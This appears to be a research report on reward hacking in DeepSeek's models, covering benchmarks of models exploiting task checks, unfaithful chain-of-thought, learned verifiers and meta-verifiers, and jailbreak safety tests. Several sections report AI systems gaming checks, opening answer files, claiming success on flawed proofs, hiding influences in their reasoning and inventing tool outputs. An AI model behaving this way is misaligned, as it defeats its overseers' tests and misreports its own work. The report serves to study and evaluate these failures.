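R1-Zero and V3 started from the same pre-trained model, V3-Base, so Thaman treats the difference in their exploit rates as strong evidence about the effects of their later training. But the gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is weaker evidence about rule-based rewards than its size suggests.

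Thaman didn't test the released R1, which most people use. In the benchmark's terms, a model is "production-aligned" if RL is only one part of a broader training process for safety and helpfulness, and such models had low rates of reward hacking. R1 had some safety and helpfulness training but much more reasoning RL than a typical chatbot, so its rate could fall almost anywhere between those of V3 and R1-Zero.

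V3 isn't a clean control either. Thaman describes its post-training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, but V3 had conventional post-training, which DeepSeek describes as ending with RL. The comparison is therefore probably between two models that both had some RL in their training.

Thaman acknowledges most of this and calls the test "a controlled observational comparison rather than a single-variable ablation", meaning that the models differ in more than one way. The most important difference is that V3 was trained on many examples of what people want when they ask for something, and R1-Zero was not. Those examples presumably taught V3 that a request for a report on a trained model is a request to train the model. R1-Zero's high rate could come from rewards that taught it to look for whatever passes the check, or from never having been taught what users mean. The first explanation would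 count against rule-based rewards, but the second would count only against using them alone. Testing the released R1 could help separate the two, because it had both rule-based rewards and training on what users mean.

Thaman's comparison of models within each company gives some support to the first explanation. OpenAI's rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, and in all four companies the model that relies more on reasoning RL has the higher rate. But Thaman concedes that the reasoning models also differ in capability and training data. The grouping takes some judgement too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, counts as the production-aligned model and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, counts as the one that leans towards reasoning.

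Some of the reported rates are impossible with the stated sample size. Thaman writes that each model attempted ten instances of each family, and counts each of the six steps as one observation, which makes 60 observations per family. A single exploit would then give a rate of 1.7%, so V3's family rates of 0.4% to 0.8% are too low. None of R1-Zero's four family rates corresponds to a whole number of exploits out of 60. Even if all 35 chains that each model attempted were added to one family, the smallest rate above zero would be about 1%. To get 0.4%, V3 would have needed at least 223 observations in that family.

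Neither the main text nor the appendix explains this. The appendix mentions 50 instances of each task in a set of smaller calibration exercises, but these are separate from the four families. Thaman may have run more tests than the paper describes, averaged the results in an undescribed way, or made a mistake. The logs and analysis scripts, which Thaman promised to release on publication, would show which of these happened.

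If the sample was 240 steps per model, 0.6% would be one or two exploits by V3 and 13.9% would be about 33 by R1-Zero, a difference far too large for chance. Even considerable errors in the decimals would therefore not change the direction of the result. But this assumes that the underlying counts are sound, and the paper's impossible percentages and reconstructed transcripts give readers some reason to wait for the logs before accepting it.

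Thaman reports that R1-Zero succeeded on 81.2% of multi-step tool tasks in 15 minutes each, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.5%. This is puzzling because R1-Zero had no training with tools and often mixed languages, and METR found that R1, a more polished model, had trouble issuing one valid command at a time. Thaman's tasks may be easier than METR's. Thaman describes a single standard set-up for all the models and doesn't mention adapting it for R1-Zero.

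### Written proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of the training, so proof problems show how R1 reasons when a correct final answer isn't enough. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model attempted each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

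R1 averaged 2.0 points, less than 5% of the maximum, and scored only on the two easiest problems. An update to R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 averaged 12.6, the highest of the eleven models. But the problems had been public for some time by then, and the judges knew which model they were grading, which may explain part of the improvement.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The models' tendency to claim success is consistent with training on rule-based rewards, which favour a guess over an admission of failure. Petrov and colleagues also saw models assume that a pattern in small cases always holds, as in the example of points on a circle. In a contest with numerical answers, this assumption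 often gives the right answer.

Many models also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't ask for one. This habit led Alibaba's QwQ to a wrong answer on one problem. It correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods such as GRPO, which teach a model to treat every problem as having an answer to extract.

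This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because human experts graded the proofs and R1 had no flawed check to exploit. The result also doesn't point to a problem specific to R1's rewards. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.5, so R1's failure was typical of its time. The test didn't include V3, so it can't show whether RL made the proofs better or worse. It does show that R1's high competition scores on numerical answers did not mean it could justify an answer.

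The same study supports DeepSeek's distrust of neural graders. Petrov and colleagues asked three language models to grade the proofs, and gave them the marking scheme and a verified solution. Human experts had scored R1's proofs at 2.0, but o4-mini gave them 6.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14.9 and o3-mini 19.3. Training R1 on o3-mini's grades would have rewarded it for proofs that were nearly all wrong. The researchers also found that o4-mini, the most accurate of the three, favored OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points than competitors' models after accounting for the human scores.

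### Would R1 admit to using a shortcut?

If a chain of thought accurately describes what the model is doing, a person or program reading it can catch reward hacking that the verifier can't. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the factors that determined the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

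Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to questions. When this changed R1's answer, R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for V3. To count, the reasoning had to attribute the change to the professor, not merely repeat the sentence. The rates were lower for other hints, at 34% for a long argument in favor of one option and 25% for a black square next to the suggested option. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and a model changed its answer, none of the models gave the user's question as the reason.

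This comparison is also between V3 and a model trained from the same base, and here the model with more rule-based RL does better. Chua and Evans suggest that the rewards explain the difference. A neural reward model that reads the whole response may penalise a model for saying that it deferred to a professor, because the admission looks like confusion or a mistake. A rule that checks only the final answer would not penalise the admission. To test this, they used GPT-4o as a reward model, and it gave higher scores to responses that hid the influence. In one example, the honest response got 0 and the other got 9. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o was standing in for reward models that developers keep private, but it suggests that R1's training had an advantage unrelated to the verifier's accuracy. R1 may have lost part of that advantage in the last stage of training, when the safety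 model also scored its reasoning.

Other tests have produced very different figures for how often R1 admits to using hints. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of hint and found that R1 admitted to using them 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models and measured 74.8% for R1. Young thinks the rate was probably higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of admissions, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed. When Young scored the same R1 responses with a second method, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, the rate rose by 20 points to 94.8%.

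R1 also switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong, in 41.2% of cases, the second-highest rate of the 12 models. Most of these switches reflect suggestibility rather than gaming. The hint closest to reward hacking told the model that an automatic grader would look for a particular letter. Across all 12 models, the models acknowledged breaking rules more often than giving in to social pressure. They mentioned the grader hint in their reasoning in 77.7% of the cases where it worked, compared with 35.5% for a hint that the model had given the same answer before.

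In a rougher count based on key words, R1 mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 95.5% of cases and in its final answer in 72.5%. This gap was one of the smallest in the study, and several other models almost never mentioned the hint in their final answers.

Young cites two results from other work that cast more doubt on catching reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. For the model, a shortcut that earns a reward is a helpful hint. When Chen and colleagues used RL to make a model rely on hints more, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young doesn't identify that model, but the result suggests that a reward hack learned in training may show up in the reasoning less often than a hint that a tester adds afterwards.

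These tests don't reward the model for following a hint, so they can't show how often R1 would game a check. They show how likely a reader would be to notice it, which ranges from almost certain to very unlikely depending on the hint and the judge.

### Reconciling METR's result with the benchmark

METR and Thaman tested different models, which alone could explain the difference. R1's later training may have removed some of the habits that R1-Zero showed. But Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that R1 showed behavior resembling specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) in a chess test, as Thaman mentions. The released model may therefore still have this tendency.

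METR and Thaman also counted different things. METR looked for forbidden functions and faked speed, the kinds of cheating it had seen before. Thaman's rules also flag an agent that skips a required step or opens a file of answers. A person skimming a run might mistake either for carelessness or initiative. The two definitions overlap most in the performance tasks, where R1-Zero had its highest rate, 15.8%.

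The two checks for cheating also differed in thoroughness. Thaman's classifier went through the log of every run, whereas METR's reviewers read only some of them. Suppose R1 cheated in 13.9% of runs, as R1-Zero did in the benchmark. A reviewer who read five runs would have a 47% chance of seeing no cheating, and one who read ten would have a 22% chance. For 42 runs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. METR's result is therefore good evidence against a rate that high only if the reviewers read most of the runs, which is unlikely given that the review is described as "brief" and as covering "some" runs.

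METR observed that R1 was a weak agent, which makes METR's result even less informative. Many of the runs made little progress, so R1 had few chances to cheat, and using them would have taken more skill than it showed elsewhere. The two evaluations are compatible with a released R1 that rarely cheats, and with one that cheats about as often as R1-Zero when it gets far enough into a task to find a shortcut. The benchmark makes it likely that R1-Zero took shortcuts more often than V3, but how much more often is uncertain until someone checks the logs.

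## Which rewards do DeepSeek's later models use, and what have tests of them shown?

After R1, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for problems with checkable answers and used learned judges for a growing share of the rest. By late 2025 it was using a neural network to grade a model it was training to write mathematical proofs, a task it had left out of R1's training. In DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, the model being trained also acts as the judge. Outsiders have tested these models mostly for capability, so there is little evidence on whether they engage in reward hacking.

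The table lists what DeepSeek has published about each model's rewards. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer.

| Model | What rules score | What a learned judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | No description found | No description found |
| V3.1-Terminus | Probably as for V3.2 | Probably as for V3.2 |
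| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The layout of the response | Proofs |
| V3.2 | Reasoning and agent tasks | General requests, with a rubric for each prompt |
| V3.2-Speciale | Reasoning tasks with checkable answers | Proofs, by DeepSeekMath-V2's method |
| V4 | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify, with rubrics |

R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1, did better than the original on written proofs, but DeepSeek appears not to have explained how its rewards differed. The evidence on V3.1's rewards is indirect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its December 2025 model, states that V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, shared a post-training strategy with the experimental V3.2-Exp, and that V3.2 kept V3.2-Exp's pipeline.

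DeepSeek was already using generative judges before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier, describes using V3 to judge answers to open-ended questions by voting. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0%, or 89.6% when it took the majority of six votes.

### V3.2's rules and rubrics

To make V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six domains: maths, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists generated training examples for the final model, which then went through thousands of steps of RL. This stage mixed reasoning, agent work and general requests so that the model wouldn't lose one skill while learning another. DeepSeek used rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks on outcome, response length and language consistency.

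For R1, DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it feared reward hacking. In V3.2, the learned judge's scores are part of the long mixed stage, and DeepSeek's description of the rewards doesn't mention reward hacking. Rubrics may have made the judge harder to exploit, since a criterion such as "gives the dates of all three treaties" depends less on taste than a general helpfulness score does. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a rubric, a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit as training went on.

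DeepSeek also changed how the scores affect the model. V3.2's version of GRPO still subtracts the group's average from each score but no longer divides by the standard deviation. If a verifier wrongly accepts one answer out of 16, that answer's advantage is now 0.94, compared with 3.87 under R1's formula. The change also shrinks the language reward's outsized penalty for small amounts of Chinese. If all 16 answers are wrong and one has a tenth of its words in Chinese, that answer's advantage is now about −0.09 instead of −3.87. DeepSeek doesn't comment on the change, so it may have had other reasons for it.

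The length penalty could teach the model to give up early on hard problems. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their accuracy scores cancel out and the shortest answer gets the highest reward. In coding, the penalty could also favor a lookup table over a real solution, because the table may be shorter. DeepSeek doesn't give the size of the penalty, so it's hard to tell whether either effect matters.

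### Agents that can reach their environment

V3.2's training included more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), one reader's notes on the technical report, describes how the tasks were built and checked. For coding, DeepSeek turned real GitHub issues and their fixes into working environments with unit tests. For search, several models wrote questions with verifiable answers, and a generative reward model filtered them. For general tasks, such as planning a trip within constraints, an agent produced the environment, the tools, the task and the program that checks the result.

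These checks are rules in the same sense as R1's, but the setting is riskier because an agent that runs commands and changes files may be able to reach the grader, which R1-Zero could not do. The general tasks add another risk because a model wrote the checking programs. If that model tended to make a particular mistake, such as never checking that a booking exists, the mistake could recur across many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen's experiment suggests that shared errors of this kind are the ones a model learns.

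### Why a correct answer was no longer enough

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers is not enough in maths, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. They also report that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Petrov and colleagues had found the same when they asked language models to grade proofs.

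A fixed program can check a proof written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so DeepSeek needed a grader that could read prose. The company started with 17,503 contest problems, had a variant of V3.2-Exp write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

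DeepSeek then used RL to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it one of the three scores. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where the format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. So DeepSeek trained its learned judge with a rule, which compares the judge's number with an expert's. The rule has a weakness for guessers, because a verifier that always answers 0.5 earns at least half the reward on every proof.

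Shao and colleagues were more concerned about another weakness, which they call a "critical vulnerability". The reward checks the verifier's score but not the reasoning behind it. If a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that might be zero, a verifier that scores it 0 but reports a non-existent algebra error still gets full reward. RL would then reinforce the invented error along with the correct score. R1's maths reward has the same gap, since it checks the final answer and not the reasoning that led to it.

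### The check on the verifier

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's assessment. It judges whether the faults the verifier listed are real and whether they justify the score. Experts first graded a set of assessments as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to match their grades. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

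$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score backed by invented faults earns nothing if the meta-verifier detects the invention. The average quality of the verifier's assessments, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. However, DeepSeek had already used the meta-verifier's grades as a reward, so reward hacking could also have produced the rise, and Shao and colleagues don't give expert grades for the same assessments.

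The meta-verifier is also a neural network, so its judgments need checking too. Shao and colleagues argue that it helps because checking whether a listed fault is real is easier than finding faults from scratch, and models learn to do it from fewer examples. That is plausible, but the meta-check, as they describe it, applies mainly to faults the verifier has listed. It does less to catch faults the verifier missed, which are the errors that would let a bad proof earn full marks.

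### Rewarding the model for admitting mistakes

The next step was to train a proof generator, with the verifier's score as its reward. When DeepSeek asked the generator to assess its own proofs, it tended to claim they were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

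$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the meta-grade for the model's self-assessment multiplied by a measure of how close the model's score for its own proof is to the verifier's. The rewards below are for a meta-grade of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
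| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike R1's maths rule, which gave no credit for admitting doubt, this reward gives a model with a flawed proof a higher score if it admits the flaw. When a proof is either fully right or fatally flawed, claiming success raises the model's expected reward only if it thinks the proof is more likely right than wrong. The prompt also warns the model, "You CAN'T cheat! If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" However, a false claim that the verifier misses still earns the full reward.

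As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose errors are harder to find, so DeepSeek alternated between training the verifier and training the generator. In the last two rounds, it labelled the new proofs without human experts. The verifier assessed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on each assessment that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got 1. The procedure left any other proof to be labelled by experts or discarded.

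Repeated readings help catch flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If it detects a certain flaw in 10% of its readings, eight readings will find it 57% of the time and 64 readings 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, the proof will pass every time, and DeepSeek's procedure will label it correct and train the next verifier on that label. The risk is greater because the generator starts each round from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same flaws. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report the level of agreement or how often the verifier accepts flawed proofs.

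The final results are the best evidence that the generator didn't simply learn to fool the verifier. Mathematicians graded its best proofs for three contests and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. A generator that had learned only to get high scores from the verifier would have done badly with human graders. However, DeepSeek arranged the grading, and the proofs were picked from a large search, with at least 64 candidates per problem and 64 assessments of each. The results show that the verifier can pick out good proofs, but not how many bad ones it rewarded in training.

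DeepSeek used the same dataset and reward method to train V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2 trained only on reasoning and with a weaker length penalty. DeepSeek (2025) reported that the model achieved gold-level results in four maths and programming competitions.

### V4 as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview of two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek again trained specialists with GRPO and used rule-based verifiers or test cases where answers were easy to check. For other tasks, it used a generative reward model and rubrics instead of reward models that output only a number, like the two it had used for R1.

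The judge and the model in training are the same network. DeepSeek applies RL to its judging as well as its answers, and claims that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and needs few human annotations. It gives no measurements of that robustness. The design does answer one of DeepSeek's earlier objections to neural reward models, that a separate network must be retrained as the model changes. But a model that misses an error when writing an answer may also miss it when grading that answer. Petrov and colleagues' finding that o4-mini overrated proofs by OpenAI's models suggests a similar risk, although it concerned sibling models, not a single model grading itself.

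DeepSeek no longer finishes with a mixed RL stage. Instead, the final V4 model writes its own responses and learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of more than ten specialists, a method called on-policy distillation. It minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The KL term measures how far the final model's probabilities are from the specialist's, and is zero when they match.

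In this last stage, the model faces no verifier, so it can't discover a new way to game one, but it could still inherit a shortcut from a specialist. If the coding specialist took a certain shortcut in a fifth of its attempts, the final model would have to do the same to match it exactly. A shortcut that the specialist used once in a thousand attempts would have almost no effect on the sum, so the final model might never learn it. R1's second fine-tuning kept only correct solutions, but DeepSeek doesn't describe an equivalent filter for V4. The description covers the V4 preview, and DeepSeek may have trained later V4 releases differently.

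The sections of *DeepSeek-V4* on post-training, evaluation and future work don't mention reward hacking, but they describe a system that could help detect it. DeepSeek runs agent tasks in sealed environments, hundreds of thousands at a time, and keeps an ordered log of every command and its result. It lists three uses for the logs: resuming interrupted tasks, tracing the origin of each change, and replaying sessions. DeepSeek could also use the logs to check its own training data for exploits, with the kind of automatic search Thaman ran.

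### A departure from R1's choice?

DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 still use rules to reward answers that a program can check. For general requests, where rules can't work, DeepSeek has replaced one kind of neural judge with another.

DeepSeek's rewards for proofs differ most from R1's, because DeepSeek had to get around the three objections to process reward models that it raised in its January 2025 preprint. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids defining steps by judging the whole proof. Experts supplied the early labels, and repeated machine checks supplied the later ones. To limit hacking, DeepSeek uses the meta-verifier and retrains the verifier in every round, which takes the extra resources it wanted to avoid using for R1. DeepSeek now treats hacking of a learned grader as a problem it can manage with those resources. Its published results support that for contest proofs, but there is no comparison run without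 the meta-verifier to show how much of the success depends on it.

One test setup for V4 also combines the two approaches. The model writes proofs in prose, checks them itself, and uses those that pass to guide formal versions in Lean. Only formal proofs accepted by a strict checking program count, so mistakes in the model's own checking waste effort but earn no credit. DeepSeek describes this as a way of evaluating V4, not as a training reward.

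### What outside tests have measured

Few of the 2026 benchmarks for reward hacking give results for DeepSeek's newer models. Among DeepSeek models, Thaman compares V3 with R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a known weakness in command-line tasks and counts how often agents exploit it. Telling agents not to hack lowered the rate without eliminating it, and for most models the rate fell further as the instructions revealed more about the weakness. The researchers also ran four models, none from DeepSeek, on two other tests, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. ImpossibleBench would suit V3.2 and V4 well because its tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating.

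*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in long coding tasks and cites V4-Pro's model card, so it is the most likely place to find a figure for V4. There appear to be no published tests of reward hacking in R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 or DeepSeekMath-V2.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 but did not test for gaming. It compared costs and ran nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. Its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models covered performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption.

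CAISI found that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about level with US models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had settled on before seeing any results, V4-Pro was about eight months behind. This difference might look like evidence of gaming.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths, numerical answers) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
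| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software engineering, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4-Pro does best where answers are easy to check and worst on the unpublished tasks. This resembles METR's finding that R1's lead over V3 in competition programming nearly vanished on longer practical work. Training that exploited familiar kinds of test could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary specialisation, a favourable choice of benchmarks or overlap between public questions and training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require reading V4-Pro's successful attempts and counting those in which it cheated. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 74%, but CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other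 evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models hack computer systems, which is different from reward hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the tests used narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks, and the open models' safeguards were easy to bypass. The agents were supposed to break into the simulated networks, so these scores don't show whether V4-Pro would break into its own grader without being told to.

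The missing test for cheating is more pressing for V4-Pro because, if the model has a tendency to cheat, it is much better able than R1 to act on it. METR's review of R1 was weak evidence partly because R1 could barely work as an agent. V4-Pro solves 67.9% of the tasks on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, by DeepSeek's own measurement, and V3.2 solved 46.4%. DeepSeek has published V4's weights, so outside researchers with enough computing power could run the tests.

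## What do DeepSeek's published safety evaluations cover?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published results on about twenty capability benchmarks and no safety scores. Its paper described the harmlessness reward model but didn't report how often R1 gave harmful answers.

DeepSeek published its safety evaluations eight months later, in the supplement to the Nature paper, following the reviewers' comments. They deal with harmful content, such as instructions for crimes or insults aimed at a group. The supplement also added a much shorter section on reward hacking by the helpfulness model.

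### The model and the service

Guo and colleagues report most results twice, once for R1 alone and once for R1 inside DeepSeek's official service, which adds a risk-control system. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the service withdraws the response.

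A message that avoids the words on the fixed keyword list never reaches V3, even if R1's reply is harmful. People who download the weights get neither the keyword check nor the V3 review, so DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar system.

### Public benchmarks

DeepSeek evaluated R1 on six public safety benchmarks. It took the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, and ran the other two itself. With risk control, R1 averaged 95.0%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (95.3%). Without risk control, R1 averaged 85.9%, the lowest in the comparison.

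One benchmark, HarmBench, accounts for the whole drop. R1 scored 89.3% on it with risk control and 35.0% without. DeepSeek attributes this weakness to intellectual property questions, because R1 writes out copyrighted song lyrics on request. That probably explains part of the gap, but the safety report gives no score without those questions. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and scored only the final answer, the result without risk control rose to 58.0%. R1's reasoning therefore often contained unsafe material that its answer left out, even though the safety reward model had scored both.

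### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, made up of 20 Chinese questions in each of 28 categories and their English translations. GPT-4o labelled every response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak instructions.

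| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Refused, direct question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
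| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Without risk control, R1 gave slightly more unsafe answers to direct questions than GPT-4o. On questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, 28.9% of its responses were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 6.6% when risk control was on. DeepSeek's claim that R1 performs "exceptionally well" in this category is therefore true only of the service, which includes risk control.

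DeepSeek then translated the test into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for less common languages, which gave 9,330 questions in total. A safe answer earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0. R1 without risk control scored 74.2% of the available points and GPT-4o 75.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude from this that R1 still shows "a moderate level of safety standard". Under this scoring, a model that refused every question would score 80%, more than either of them. R1's lowest score in any language was 66.8%, in Vietnamese, whereas GPT-4o fell below 60% in two languages and V3 in one.

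Under jailbreaks, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o, though DeepSeek notes that other companies' scores include the effect of any external filters they use. With DeepSeek's own filter, R1's rate was 4.3%, lower than that of any other company's model, but the service achieved this by refusing 87.3% of the questions. The filtered service also gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions, presumably because jailbreak wording tends to trigger the filter. People who use DeepSeek's website therefore get a much safer system than developers who run the downloaded weights on their own.

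In the table's plain rows, where neither model has an external filter, V3 was much harder to jailbreak than R1. The safety report doesn't explain why. The rule-based rewards may have weakened R1's tendency to refuse, because a refusal could never earn the accuracy reward in thousands of training steps on maths and code. But the two models' safety training also differed, and DeepSeek published no test that separates these causes.

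### Does any of it test reward hacking?

In each of these tests, a user asks for something, R1 replies in text, and a judge labels the reply. R1 has no score to game, files to edit or commands to run, so the tests don't measure reward hacking or how it behaves as an agent.

One public benchmark, a collection of attacks on a model by Anthropic's testers, includes prompts about deception and cheating, and DeepSeek's own test has a category for academic ethics. These measure whether the model helps a person cheat, which is different from reward hacking. A model could refuse to write a student's essay and still hard-code the answers to a set of unit tests.

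A more relevant risk-control standard forbids responses that invent actions the assistant can't perform, such as sending an email or transferring files. METR saw R1 do something similar, making up the output of tools that had never run. However, DeepSeek describes the keyword list as terms from ethical and safety scenarios, so an ordinary request to run a script would probably never trigger a review. DeepSeek also doesn't report how often R1 breaks this standard.

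The safety report covers R1 and V3 but not R1-Zero, the model with the highest exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark. The supplement does include R1-Zero's score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions about the format of its answer. R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for V3-Base, 83.3% for R1 and 86.1% for V3. Rule-rewarded training alone therefore made R1-Zero worse at following such instructions than V3-Base, the model it was trained from. This supports the less damaging explanation of R1-Zero's shortcuts, that it had never learned what users mean by a request, though following format instructions is only a small part of understanding requests.

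DeepSeek audited GPT-4o, the judge in its safety tests, by comparing a sample of the model's labels with human labels, and found that they agreed more than 95% of the time. On HarmBench, DeepSeek replaced the usual grader, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, because that model's results were unreliable. DeepSeek didn't publish an audit of the checks used to train R1.

A test on new problems is the nearest substitute for an audit of R1's reward checks. DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which it says was released after R1's training, so R1 could not have memorised the answers. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1, 3.3 for V3 and 6.2 for human participants. This is good evidence that R1's gains in maths are real. R1 also scored 256.7 on this and another contest combined, above the 251.5 needed to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. However, it did poorly when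 Petrov and colleagues tested it on the Olympiad's written proofs.

### What peer review added

Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that the review was "a very welcome precedent". He said it is very hard to evaluate the risks of such systems unless companies share much of this process publicly. Science News also said it is rare for an AI company to let outside scientists examine its models for a journal publication.

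Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' output. When the referees pressed DeepSeek on this, it replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Tunstall said he couldn't be 100% sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without such copying.

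Scientific American's account of the review doesn't mention reward hacking, and DeepSeek hasn't published the answers that R1's rules rewarded, so passing the review is only weak evidence that those rules were sound.

### Outside ratings of DeepSeek's disclosure

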